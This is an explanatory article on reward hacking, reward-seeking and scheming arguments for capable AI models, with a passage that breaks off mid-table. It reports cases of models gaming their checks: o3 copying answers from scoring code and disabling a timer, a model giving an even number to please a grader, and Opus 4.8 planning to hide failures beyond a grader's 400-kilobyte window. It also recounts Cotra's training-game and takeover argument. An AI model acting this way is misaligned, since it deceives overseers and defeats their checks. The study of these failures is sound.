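# Whether smarter AI models have more reason to exploit the gap between what a judge rewards and what the judge wants

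## What a judge says, what a judge rewards and what a judge wants

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, another language model applying a rubric, or a program that runs tests. Automated judges are also called graders.

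No judge's scores match what the judge wants in every case. A model that can tell the two apart may do better in training by following the scores, and some AI safety researchers argue that more capable models have more to gain from doing so. Assessing that argument requires defining what a judge "wants" when the judge is wrong about the facts, undecided, or a piece of software. It also requires distinguishing between a model that benefits from a mistaken score and one that is trying to get the score.

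### Training on ratings and on tests

Training on human ratings took its familiar form in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built in three steps. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3, a text-predicting model, learned to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The researchers fitted it so that the difference between two answers' numbers predicts which one a contractor would pick:

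P(contractor prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. In the last step, the reinforcement learning itself, the language model answered new prompts and the reward model, rather than the contractors, scored its answers.

The researchers also subtracted a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which grows as the model π makes an answer y to a prompt x more probable than the imitation-trained model π₀ did. The penalty keeps the model from optimising too hard against the reward model. Without such a penalty, language models have learned to write text that gets very high reward-model scores but poor ratings from people, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out.

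This process creates gaps between what is rewarded and what is wanted at several points. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users meant. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time. The researchers also introduced one mismatch on purpose. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The method still worked. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

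For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers with a program instead of relying on ratings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. They cost almost nothing, return the same score every time, and are unaffected by flattery. But they cover little of the work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

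A rubric lists criteria with positive or negative weights. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. With criteria worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −2, an answer that meets the first criterion and commits the fault scores (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) ranks all such judges below an imaginary "oracle" that would return the true verdict on every criterion.

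It is unclear how much a judge's errors matter in practice. Plesner and colleagues trained small open models on medical, legal and financial questions under a range of model judges, then had three frontier models grade the results. The judges that agreed most with the frontier models did not reliably produce the best models, and a cheap open judge, chosen after the results were known, gave 95% of the available improvement on average. A very weak judge left the smallest model well below where it had started. These results are reassuring about ordinary grading errors, but less informative about errors that always favour the same kind of bad answer, because the frontier models may share them.

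### A request for a sorting function

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and scores it by the share of tests it passes, where the tests check whether the output is in ascending order. She wants a function she can use in her program, one that returns the same numbers in order for any list and runs reasonably fast. Her instruction and the score are both stated preferences, because she expresses both. She may never have put her underlying wish into words, and it includes whatever she would endorse if she saw all the relevant facts.

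A function that always returns an empty list passes all of her tests, because an empty list has nothing out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this happening in a trial of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Labs. GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating them and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. The researchers gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that, like hers, checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version returned an empty list every time.

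A correct sort would also have passed the tests, so the empty list had no advantage in score, but it was easier to find. If the programmer adds a bonus for speed, the empty list scores higher than every correct sort, and her task becomes a conflict case, one where the highest-scoring output is not the one the judge wants. Wang and colleagues write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the reward that stands in for it during training, and they call the difference, Δ = r* − r̃, the proxy gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, a correct sort that passes every test has a gap of zero, while the empty list, which is worthless but gets full marks, has a gap of −1.

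Instructions can also fail to capture the underlying wish. A function that sorts correctly but overwrites the original list does what the programmer asked and may break the rest of her program. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of King Midas, who got the golden touch he had asked for, and distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, the preferences that people's choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, their interests, and their values. AI researchers often treat these as the same, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The underlying wish is closest to the preferences people would have if better informed.

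### When the wish is hard to locate

The programmer in the sorting example would recognise the empty list as rubbish as soon as she looked at it, but other judges approve a bad result even after looking at it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case from an experiment with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. The algorithm inferred a reward function from these choices, and RL trained a simulated robot on it. About 900 judgements were enough to teach one robot a backflip. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators rewarded it.

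Under the clause about relevant facts, the evaluators did not get what they wanted, because anyone who had seen the scene from the side would have withdrawn their approval. This is more sensible than equating wanting with approving, which would imply that they got what they wanted because their approval was sincere. OpenAI's remedy fits this reading. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which gave them a fact they had lacked without changing their goal.

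More facts do not always settle what a judge wants. The programmer may not have decided whether her function should put missing values first or last, and even if she were well informed, nothing about her might settle it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that preferences and values are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence of these but a poor target in itself. If that is right, some questions about what a judge wants have no answer until the judge constructs one.

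A judge's underlying wish can therefore leave some choices open and still rule out others. The programmer has no preference between the two treatments of missing values, so neither choice exploits her. She would still reject the empty list, however undecided she is about details. We can sensibly speak of a gap between what a judge rewards and what the judge wants when the judge would clearly reject the output, and an argument about exploiting the gap needs only those cases.

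When people talk about what a grader "wants", they mean either what it rewards or what its designer hoped for, since a test suite has no wants of its own. For the sorting tests, the designer is the programmer who wrote them. With InstructGPT, it is harder to say whose wishes the judge represents. The reward model summarised the contractors' choices, the contractors followed OpenAI's guidelines, and the guidelines concerned prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user's preferences should count or other people's too. Whatever the answer, a claim that a model went against the judge's wishes is incomplete unless it specifies whose wishes they were.

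### Outer and inner alignment

The evaluators preferred the clips in which the robot hand seemed to hold the object, the reward function gave high scores to such behaviour, and RL made it more common. The hand did what the training objective specified, but nobody at OpenAI wanted a hand that hovers in front of a camera. This is an outer alignment failure, in which the training objective gives high scores to behaviour its designers do not want.

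The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines outer alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment applies when a trained model pursues an objective of its own, and means closing the gap between that objective and the training objective. The paper illustrates an inner failure with an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, which is what the programmers want it to do. All the doors in training are red. In a later maze the doors are blue and various other objects are red, and the agent may turn out to have learned to go to red things instead of doors.

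Some failures are hard to classify under these two terms. InstructGPT sometimes gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that the model had generalised wrongly, remaining helpful where nobody wanted it to be. But the contractors were told to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful, and by that account the score itself was at fault. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses harmful answers of this kind to show how hard it can be to tell the two failures apart. One contributor to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a forum discussion, proposes deciding in advance which outcomes to attribute to the reward and which to the training process.

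The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects dividing alignment into outer and inner problems as a plan of work. Under that plan, developers write down what people want as a training objective, train on it, and get the AI to adopt that objective as its only goal. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes Turner's essay as arguing that each step adds a needless difficulty or assumption. The last step looks especially awkward when the score is flawed. A model whose only goal was to pass the sorting tests would count as perfectly inner-aligned, yet it would return the empty list.

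Outer alignment is about what the reward function specifies, according to some contributors to the forum discussion. They are correcting a common shorthand, in which outer alignment means getting an AI to know what people want and inner alignment means getting it to care. They argue that a sufficiently powerful model will know what people want in any case. Under their definition, a model can understand perfectly well what the programmer wants while its training rewards something else.

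### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, whether or not the model understands that it is a flaw. Some researchers call it hacking only when optimising the flawed score makes true performance worse. GenProg's empty list meets this stricter definition too, because the buggy program it replaced had sorted correctly some of the time.

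Reward-seeking concerns how a model arrives at its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. It also allows a model to be a reward-seeker on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

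A system can hack without seeking reward. GenProg's sorting programs, for example, had no beliefs. Gabriel recounts how an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to run up its score and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count such cases as reward-seeking, because the agent had no notion of a grader. Language models can also hack this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped. The habit may have been rewarded in training, and the model can continue it without thinking about scores. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since awareness of a grader comes in degrees.

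A model can also seek reward without hacking. Suppose the programmer fixes her tests so that they compare the output with the numbers she put in. A reward-seeking model that believes these tests will catch any trick has good reason to write a function that really sorts, and it does.

An incentive is the extra reward that a behaviour would earn in training, whatever goes on inside the model. With a speed bonus in place, any system has an incentive to return the empty list. A motivation, by contrast, is what a trained model's behaviour is organised around, and it shows in how that behaviour changes when the model's beliefs change. On the repaired tests, a model motivated to help the programmer and a model motivated to get the marks may write the same function. Their behaviour differs only once they believe that the tests reward one thing and the programmer wants another.

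## The argument that a smarter model has more to gain from the gap

Most of the time, the output that scores best in training is also the one the judge wants. Some AI safety researchers argue that the exceptions matter more as models improve. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training includes conflict cases, where the two come apart.
2. More capable models recognise more of these cases.
3. In a conflict case, training pays for siding with the score.
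4. Training turns that payment into a motivation, so that the model comes to aim at the score or at something closely tied to it.
5. The motivation carries over to situations that did not come up in training.

Premises 1 to 3 concern incentive. Anyone who accepts them should expect a more capable model to have more to gain from exploiting the gap, but can still doubt that any model is trying to exploit it. Premises 4 and 5 concern motivation, and a prediction that models will seek approval outside training depends on all five.

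Premise 3 holds only if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, although it sounds true by definition. If a rater reliably prefers the longer of two answers, a model can gain reward by writing longer ones. It can't gain anything by anticipating random mistakes, such as a tired rater hitting the wrong button on one comparison in fifty.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Christiano (2021) gives an early version of the argument without making any claim about what models want. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines an AI that does a job, such as making money for its owner, and also answers questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. To teach the AI to answer questions, the owner picks ones that people can reliably answer and trains it to match their answers.

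The owner hopes that the AI will learn to report what it believes, which Christiano calls the intended policy. But an AI that predicts what a person would say will match the training answers just as well, and will give wrong answers to questions that a person could not have answered. More generally, Christiano worries about an "instrumental policy", which gives good answers only because they keep its training error low. If the people who supplied the training answers made predictable mistakes, this policy will have lower training error than an honest AI because it reproduces those mistakes.

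*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond. For any plan, a part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. The aim is therefore to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening in the room.

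The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator checks which point holds the diamond and answers that it is in the vault, or in a robber's pack. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two agree whenever a person can see what is going on, but only the translator reports the theft when a thief has fooled the camera.

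Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people labelling the training examples ever make a mistake, the simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake. If the labellers never make one, the two reporters score equally well, and it isn't obvious which of them training would produce.

A model might still end up answering honestly because that is easier to learn. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, and the simplest way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding. According to Christiano, a large share of the optimists in machine learning expect sufficiently smart models to generalise this way. But an AI that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to predict their answers, while translating its own understanding into ordinary language may take new machinery. If so, honesty's advantage in simplicity probably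 shrinks as models get better at predicting people.

Christiano suggested removing the conflict cases, which would undercut premise 1. Trainers would stop asking the AI to match human answers and would correct it only when one answer was unambiguously worse than another. He thought this still had a lot of problems and wasn't sure they could be solved.

### Alex and the training game

Cotra (2022) gives the best-known statement of the full argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company called Magma training a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex's training has much the same stages as InstructGPT's, but the reinforcement learning covers tasks from mathematical puzzles to business advice, with rewards from both human ratings and automatic measures. Cotra assumes that Magma is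 racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this method is enough to build one, and that the company takes only the obvious safety precautions. She explores where these assumptions lead without claiming that all of them are true.

Cotra bases premise 2 on what she calls situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is, how its training works and how its actions affect the people in charge. Situational awareness comes in degrees. A dog may understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren know a fair amount about how teachers mark. Cotra expects Alex to be more like an English student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect grades.

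Her reasons come from the work Alex does. Alex learns something from every rating about what people look for and what they miss. Magma wants it to automate machine-learning research, which includes designing reward signals and building the web pages where raters enter their scores. Alex can also read what people have written about training models like itself. It would be hard for Magma to hide all this without making Alex much less useful, so in her story Alex gains this knowledge as it becomes more capable.

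This knowledge helps Alex earn more reward because the raters are sometimes wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the earth goes round the sun, it would probably have earned more reward by lying or softening the news than by reporting it plainly. Cotra would be surprised if Magma's engineers had no comparable blind spots. Alex would also have milder opportunities, such as charming its raters the way a barista charms customers for tips. It could also improve the everyday efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which everyone notices, while making the chain more vulnerable to rare shortages.

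Cotra calls the resulting behaviour "playing the training game". Alex makes its conduct look as good as possible to Magma, and knowingly disregards what Magma intends whenever that conflicts with getting reward. Straightforward honesty could earn as much reward as this strategy only if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more. This is the same tie as the one between the translator and the simulator, but it applies to everything the model does.

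Hiring better judges would help only up to a point. In the supplement to the essay, Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex answers questions from people who think the earth is flat, while people who know it is round grade its honesty. Alex would then have no reason to humour the flat-earthers. But Magma will eventually run out of better-informed graders, and Alex can behave as though the best available ones are always watching. Even the best graders can penalise correct answers, as the medieval Church's most learned scholars would have done in astronomy.

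Cotra gives similar replies to other proposals. Using a wide variety of graders would cancel out some biases, but flattery works on nearly everyone. Magma could also set traps, such as an apparent chance to hack the page where raters enter scores, and punish Alex for falling for them. Cotra accepts that traps would make Alex warier, even of some real opportunities, because it could not always tell the two apart. She considers outright tampering a more speculative danger than flattery, because people who discovered it would react much more strongly.

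These replies make it plausible that some conflict cases would survive ordinary precautions, but they don't show how many. The number matters because looking for conflict cases takes effort that a model could put into the task itself. Cotra says that even a few would make it worthwhile for Alex to keep looking. But if checking whether the judge is mistaken helps on only one task in ten thousand, a model that checks on every task may score worse than one that doesn't check.

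Most safety problems ease as models get better at applying what training has taught them, but Cotra expects this one to get worse, because a model that plays the training game is applying its training well. She fears that whatever strategy produces Alex's white lies will lead Alex to seize control once it is powerful enough. She doesn't think the lies themselves would be a disaster, since employees and advertisers tell white lies all the time. The conclusion that Alex would seize control needs premises 4 and 5 and further assumptions about power.

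### From an incentive to a motive

Cotra's essay engaged little with the research literature on deep learning, and Ngo and colleagues set out to ground arguments like hers in it. They describe "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the scoring only where it predicts that nobody will notice. For instance, a model might lie only when researchers' tools for inspecting its inner workings could not expose the lie. Developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, so training favours the kinds they miss, and it becomes hard to tell from outside whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it more carefully.

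Ngo and colleagues base premise 4 on the rule of thumb that, other things equal, models are more likely to learn the goals that go along most consistently with reward. If raters on many tasks reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, being as convincing as possible brings in more reward than telling the truth, and training reinforces being convincing. They also cite a small piece of evidence that larger models are better at picking up consistent errors. When researchers put examples with false labels into a model's prompt, smaller models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods. That supports premise 2, although a pattern in a prompt is much easier to spot than one spread over months of training.

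Ngo and colleagues argue that a very capable model wouldn't necessarily adopt its developers' goals just because it understood them, since a model doesn't choose its own goals. The training algorithm selects them, and it favours low error and simplicity, whether or not the result is what anyone hoped for. This is a good answer to the claim that understanding guarantees good goals, but it falls well short of showing that the model will pursue the score instead. Ngo and colleagues allow that a model could learn several goals at once, some good and some bad, such as valuing both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will turn up some that it considers honest and we don't.

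Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is more careful about what the motive would be. He draws a comparison with engineers who design widgets and have regular performance reviews. One engineer simply wants to make the widgets that the company rates highly. Another wants good reviews, and might want them for their own sake or to get a raise and buy a nicer house. Engineers with any of these motives may turn in identical work for years.

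Carlsmith calls an AI a training-gamer only if it understands its training and deliberately aims at some part of the process that assigns reward, like the engineer who wants good reviews. A "training saint" aims directly at the thing the process rewards. If Magma rewarded an AI for collecting gold coins, a saint would want the coins, while a training-gamer would want the reward for collecting them. Carlsmith notes that Cotra's definition of the training game doesn't clearly separate the two.

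The distinction matters for premise 4 because a conflict case rewards both kinds of model. If a flawed process rewards reports that sound confident, a training-gamer will write confidently to please the grader, and a saint will do it because it has come to value confident reports. The saint is not aligned with its developers, since it pursues the wrong goal. But it is not thinking about graders, and it may go on writing confident reports after someone tells it that the grader now prefers caution. Since both models get the same reward, we can't predict from its size which of them we will get.

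Carlsmith says that models trained on reward need not have reward as their goal. He considers the claim that they will a substantive hypothesis, but a natural one to take seriously. Goals less closely tied to reward, such as curiosity, sometimes lead a model to give up reward, and trainers can set up situations that expose and penalise these goals. A goal of getting reward never has this problem. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the related point that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning steps. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that the same justification supports rival predictions, including that AIs will end up with almost arbitrary long-term goals, because each proposed motive would produce behaviour that scores well.

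In the *Cold Takes* appendices, Cotra says she would change her mind if she saw many experiments in which researchers show that a model has some ability, reward it for using that ability, and correctly predict that it will do something else. For example, they might reward a model that can recognise red for approaching red objects, and predict that it will approach purple ones because purple is a more natural target for it to learn in training. Even if no such experiment ever succeeded, we would learn only that training reliably gets models to do what is rewarded, which a training saint also does.

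On premise 5, Ngo and colleagues point to InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions in English and turned out to follow them in French as well. It had apparently learned something general about obeying requests, which is encouraging, but a model that learned something equally general about pleasing judges would presumably carry that into new situations too. It is less clear what pleasing a judge would amount to there. Carlsmith lists several things that a model might have come to care about, such as the raters' opinions, the readings of the sensors that record its behaviour, and the number in a database. These nearly always go together in training but could lead to quite different behaviour outside it, and he thinks that only experiments will clear this up.

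### When the judge would accept an honest solution

A simple calculation suggests that whether the incentive grows steadily with capability, as premises 1 to 3 seem to imply, depends on the kind of task. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any of the works above.

The programmer's original sorting tests, which had no speed bonus, pass both a correct sort and an empty list. A model therefore gains from returning an empty list only if it can't write a correct sort. In that case, the programmer would rather be told that the model was stuck, but the empty list is the highest-scoring output the model can produce.

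Let s be the chance that a model solves a task honestly and d the chance that it finds an exploit. Assume that the two are independent, that the judge never notices an exploit, and that the model tries honest work first. A model that refuses to exploit scores s on average, and a model that is willing to scores s + d(1 − s). The gain from being willing is the difference:

d(1 − s)

| Model and task | d | s | Gain |
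|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary task | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Stronger model, ordinary task | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Weaker model, impossible task | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Stronger model, impossible task | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

On ordinary tasks, the stronger model is four and a half times as likely to find an exploit, but it has less to gain from one because it fails only a sixth as often as the weaker model when it attempts the task honestly. This is a serious objection to the simple form of the argument. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, provides some evidence of the effect in practice. Stronger models had smaller reward-hacking gaps on it, though even the strongest had one.

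However, this result depends on the numbers. If the stronger model solved 90% of tasks honestly instead of 95%, its gain would be 0.09, which is more than the weaker model's. Developers who move to harder tasks as their models improve will keep s down in this way. On an impossible task, such as writing a program whose tests contradict one another, honest skill doesn't help, so the gain is d. With the figures in the table, the stronger model has more to gain overall once about one training task in 48 is impossible.

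Catching exploits reduces the incentive to use them, but perhaps less for capable models. Suppose an exploit scores 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if the judge catches it, while an honest failure scores 0. Once the judge catches half of all exploits, a model that uses them indiscriminately does no better on average than if it had failed honestly. A model that can predict which exploits the judge will catch can use the rest and keep most of its gain, which is the selective behaviour Ngo and colleagues describe.

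### When the judge marks down the right answer

Heliocentrism in the 1400s is a different case, because the Church would have marked down the true answer. A better astronomer would have done no better. The sorting tests with the speed bonus work the same way, because the empty list scores higher than any correct sort, however well written.

Carlsmith borrows a more modern example from the journalist Kelsey Piper. A rater asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could cheerfully say yes, or it could say that it wants various things, in some sense of "want", that many of them don't help humans, and that it can't put all of its decision-making into human terms. The rater will probably prefer the cheerful answer even if the other is closer to the truth. As Carlsmith says, training will penalise honesty here whether or not the model is playing the training game.

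Suppose a judge grades 100 answers and is wrong about 10 of the questions. Two honest models agree with the judge on the other 90. The weaker model answers 2 of the 10 correctly and sincerely shares the judge's mistake on the other 8, so it scores 98. The stronger model answers 9 correctly, so it scores 91. Either model could score 100 by giving the answers the judge already believes, provided it recognises the judge's mistakes. Doing so would gain the weaker model 2 points and the stronger model 9.

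The argument that smarter models have more to gain is strongest when the judge marks down right answers. A model that shares the judge's errors loses no reward by answering honestly, but each time it learns the right answer to a question the judge gets wrong, it gains an occasion to cheat. The argument doesn't depend on impossible tasks. Nor does it weaken as models get better at honest work, which on the original sorting tests removes occasions for cheating.

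A capable model might instead change the judge's mind. Cold Takes grants that this would often work in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort, but is much less hopeful about policy, economics or sociology, where clever people stay convinced by bad arguments. The judge's mistakes also limit the gain, to 10 points in this example, and better-informed judges would lower it. Up to that limit, a model's potential gain depends on how many of the mistakes it can recognise, which requires knowing both what is true and what the judge believes.

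## Whether models can tell the reward from the intention

Premise 2 says that capable models increasingly recognise conflict cases. To do this, a model has to know both which output will score well and which one the judge wants, and it can know either without the other. A model might think hard about its grader but assume that the grader rewards whatever the user asked for. Or a model might realise that a sorting function it wrote is worthless but not know whether it will pass the tests.

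Researchers have looked for this knowledge in models' written reasoning, their answers to direct questions, and their activations, which are the numbers a network computes while producing its output.

### What models write about their graders

In tabletop games, a player "metagames" by choosing a move using something known only outside the game. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario of its task. A model can be metagaming even if it is wrong about that oversight or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

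One study examined checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from capabilities-focused RL, before any safety training. On an impossible programming task, a late checkpoint's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and whether they would detect its workaround. In a scenario with an incentive to falsify a log, the model's reasoning included the possibility that another language model might score its answer for believability, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords.

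Metagaming became more common over this training, on both capability and alignment tests. Remarks about being in an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, even though the model had not trained on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming rose on the log task while reasoning length stayed about the same.

In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to score low.

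All this is good evidence that RL can teach a model to think about how it will be judged. It is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes what is rewarded from what is intended, since a conscientious programmer also thinks about hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a transcript that gives clearer evidence of this distinction. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It could hardly have misunderstood the request. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

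Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests run before the model's release, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts by an earlier Claude model. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. Sometimes it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because of what it assumed about the grader. A model that does this is distinguishing what it thinks the grader rewards from what the task is meant to achieve, even if it is wrong about the grader.

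Other examples are more ambiguous. A user asked an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to add a post to a business's scheduling tool and keep a hashtag out of the post's body. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the model listed four things "the grader" probably checked, all of them reasonable readings of the instructions. In a different task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking what the user meant, the model guessed that the grader's clock was set to an earlier time and considered how to satisfy the grader.

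Anthropic did not see clear cases of this overt reasoning in the finished model, and bad behaviour such as misleading claims of success became less common overall. Anthropic had another Claude model review a draft of these findings, and it objected that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

The most elaborate example comes from Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8. A model grader was supposed to stop it from finishing while tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script that ran the grader. The grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, so Opus 4.8 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that range. It had also argued that the failing tests misrepresented its work and that the grader was mistaken. So it clearly distinguished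 the grader's verdict from the quality of its solution, but it may have sincerely thought the solution was good.

Written reasoning is easy to misread, partly because models use odd vocabulary. The o3 checkpoints referred to their overseers as "watchers", a "scoreboard" or an "aggregator", and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. A word's meaning could also change during training.

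A bigger problem is that models may stop writing such thoughts down. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on the log task fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released model was behaving well for better reasons or had learned not to write the reasoning down. On the impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

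### What models answer when someone asks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test by METR, which studies how well AI models can carry out software and research tasks on their own. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer and timed the program. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which had already been computed there, and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

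METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It put the question ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits *were* in line with what the user wanted. This limits the result, but it also makes the ten answers more believable, because a model that answered "no" only because the question sounded like an accusation would have done so on those tasks too.

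A model's answer to a question afterwards doesn't prove that it had the user's intention in mind when it acted, since the question itself draws attention to that intention. In its second experiment, METR instead put the information in the prompt beforehand. It gave o3 a task about speeding up a program, with added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It also exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

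Ignorance of what the user wanted is unlikely to explain these runs. However, METR points out that models might see its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. It also suspects that o3 could tell that the scientific scenario was contrived. If so, o3 might have understood the instructions and still believed that nobody would mind.

Models also try to exploit gaps that don't exist. In one of METR's programming tasks, they often assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. In another task, which allowed only a small set of operations, models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule to get a higher score or had forgotten it.

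METR compared o3's answers with its private reasoning in a small pilot with OpenAI. METR wrote an automated classifier, OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 past queries, and METR read the reasoning behind the 15 most suspicious cases. The thoughts about exploiting the scoring closely matched what o3 had said openly in its output, so at least in these cases the model was not hiding what it was doing.

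### A trick that came before the understanding

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked models' ability to tell the reward from the intention throughout training, because questioning a finished model can't show when it learned to do so. They gave models programming-contest problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed in a deliberately incomplete suite. A program could exploit the suite in three ways: by changing what Python counts as equal, by ending the test run early, or by tampering with a file that configures the tests. The model saw the problem but not the tests or their flaws. A complete test suite, which didn't affect the reward, measured true success.

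Their main model, an open one with 14 billion parameters, first got better at the task and then much worse. True success peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and fell to 0.12, while the score on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. By the end of training, the hack rate was approaching 0.65.

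At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions and asked it about three abilities. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for signs of each ability in the model's activations.

| Ability | Question about a solution | Appears in answers | Appears in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
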